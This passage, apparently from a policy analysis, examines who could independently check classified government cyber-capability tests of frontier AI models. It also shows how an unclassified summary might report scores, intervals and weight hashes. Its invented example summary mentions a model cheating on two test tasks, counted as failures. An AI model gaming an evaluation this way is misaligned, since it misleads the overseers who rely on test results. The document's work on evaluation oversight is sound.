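To help protect findings from later changes, staff could publish a hash of each finished report on the day they sign it. A congressional committee with clearance could later use the hash to check that officials had relied on the report the staff wrote. The hash would not reveal pressure on the staff before they signed.

### Who else could look?

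Five proposals or commitments would involve a party other than the NSA and CAISI. They differ most in whether that party could examine the government's work or only the developer's.

| Outside check | Access | Who pays | Examines the government's own test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | The classified benchmark, in secure facilities | The Defense Department | Yes |
| An unclassified account for Congress | Rules and criteria, with a classified annex if needed | Taxpayers, through officials' time | Its rules, but not its results |
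| The FRONTIER Act's civilian agency and licensed verifiers | Developers' practices and risk plans | Taxpayers for the agency, probably developers for the verifiers | No |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Whatever the company allows | Not publicly settled | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company's internal controls | The company | No |

Federally funded research and development centres do long-term research for the government under contract. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of them as assessors. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the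 final decision.

This is the only one of the five that would let someone outside the agencies inspect the classified tasks. But the centres would be less independent of the government than of developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay them, and the Federation itself counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. A centre that depends on the department for future contracts might hesitate to criticise the NSA's benchmark.

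The Federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and money. The time matters more than the money because a review can last at most 30 days. But the assessors could inspect the tasks, scoring software and threshold before any model arrives, leaving only a sample of transcripts to check during the review. The proposal would be better if it also required the assessors to publish a short opinion, because otherwise the public would still learn nothing.

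Five Senate Democrats wrote on 3 August to ask what the standards were for restricting a model, how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking (U.S. Senate, 2026). They requested an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The framework was still unpublished at the deadline in early September.

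The format is sensible because it would make officials decide which details are really sensitive instead of withholding everything. It would also take very little work. But the letter's questions are about rules and authority, so even a full answer might not include any test results. In a June letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) had asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers and that the centre's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. If the administration granted both requests, outsiders would get the rules and some of the results, but neither letter is binding.

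Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the case of an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could impose civil or criminal penalties on companies that didn't comply. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) adds that developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by the licensed organisations. In September the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and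 Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

The main improvement over voluntary access is that a developer couldn't refuse the review. The weakness is probably how verifiers are paid. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this model, describes a competitive market in which the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. Developers in such a market would presumably choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence deters lenience only if someone finds the bad work, which may not happen until a model has done harm. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

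The new agency would be civilian, but its head would presumably be a presidential appointee, so worries about White House influence would remain. Its verifiers also wouldn't review the NSA's benchmark, but they could reach a different conclusion about the same model. A public disagreement would give Congress a reason to ask the NSA for its evidence.

**Embedded evaluators.** In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. They could see what a government tester with four days of access can't, such as how the model changed between the test and the launch, or how the company's engineers get the best performance from it. This could help establish whether a government finding still applies to the released model. But the companies would remain in control. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit independent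 evaluation firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. Embedded evaluators would also need security clearance to compare their conclusions with a classified finding.

The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to internal controls on the capabilities and alignment of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and reports to a committee of the company's board.

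The companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, but according to a White House statement in CNA (2026), they have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they audit against are settled.

An auditor could find that a company's controls work perfectly without measuring how well its model can hack. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Under the quoted commitments, the reports go to the board, with no mention of CAISI, the NSA or the public. The signatories also differ from CAISI's testing partners. Microsoft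 has an agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but aren't among the five developers with agreements.

Auditors who already inspect a company's release controls could also help government evaluators by checking whether customers received the version the government tested and publishing a one-sentence answer. The company would have to widen the auditors' task slightly, but it would lose little by doing so if it had nothing to hide.

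### What an unclassified summary could contain

Existing guidance on AI evaluations covers much of what a summary would need. For example, NIST's AI 800-3 argues that evaluations of language models are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results. The choice of model affects what a score means.

Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 browser tasks in ExploitBench. That score of zero is exact for those tasks in that test, but it is only an estimate of the model's success rate on similar flaws. A 95% Wilson interval for that rate reaches up to about 9%, and it assumes the 41 flaws are typical of the others. A government summary should specify whether it is reporting the result on the tested tasks or estimating the success rate on similar flaws.

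UK AISI and CAISI also have a way of comparing models without revealing the tasks. They combine results from many tasks into one score, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. For a lead of *d* points,

odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(d/400)

A lead of 240 points therefore multiplies the odds of solving a task by about four. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are about 4 to 1 and it solves the task about 80% of the time.

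An unclassified summary of a classified test could then be quite short. This one is invented:

> From 2 to 20 March, the NSA and CAISI tested Model X with its classifiers off. The developer supplied the model, and the evaluators recorded the hash of its weights, printed below. They ran 60 classified tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate was still rising at that limit. Model X scored 240 points above the publicly available Model Y (95% interval: 170 to 310). Staff read 90 of the 300 transcripts and found two cases of cheating, which they counted as failures. The developer advised on the scaffold but did not see the tasks or edit this summary. Model X is below the threshold.

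An auditor or cloud company could use the hash to check whether customers are getting the tested weights. Readers would learn from the sentence about the rising success rate that the score is only a lower limit, which makes the last sentence less reassuring than it sounds. Researchers could test Model Y themselves to get a rough idea of what a 240-point lead means in practice. None of this would show an attacker how to solve a task.

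However, a series of such summaries would reveal roughly where the threshold lies. If Model X scores 240 points and is below the threshold, and a later model scores 300 and is above it, readers can infer that the threshold is probably between those scores, allowing for error. Officials who consider this dangerous could round the scores, or publish only the score or only the verdict. Researchers would find the score more useful, while a bank deciding whether to strengthen its defences might prefer the verdict.

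Readers of the summary would still have to trust the government about the quality of the 60 tasks. The summary wouldn't show whether the scorer gave credit for attacks that wouldn't work outside the test, or whether the tasks covered only one kind of hacking. Someone with clearance has to inspect the tasks for such flaws and be free to say publicly if they are bad.
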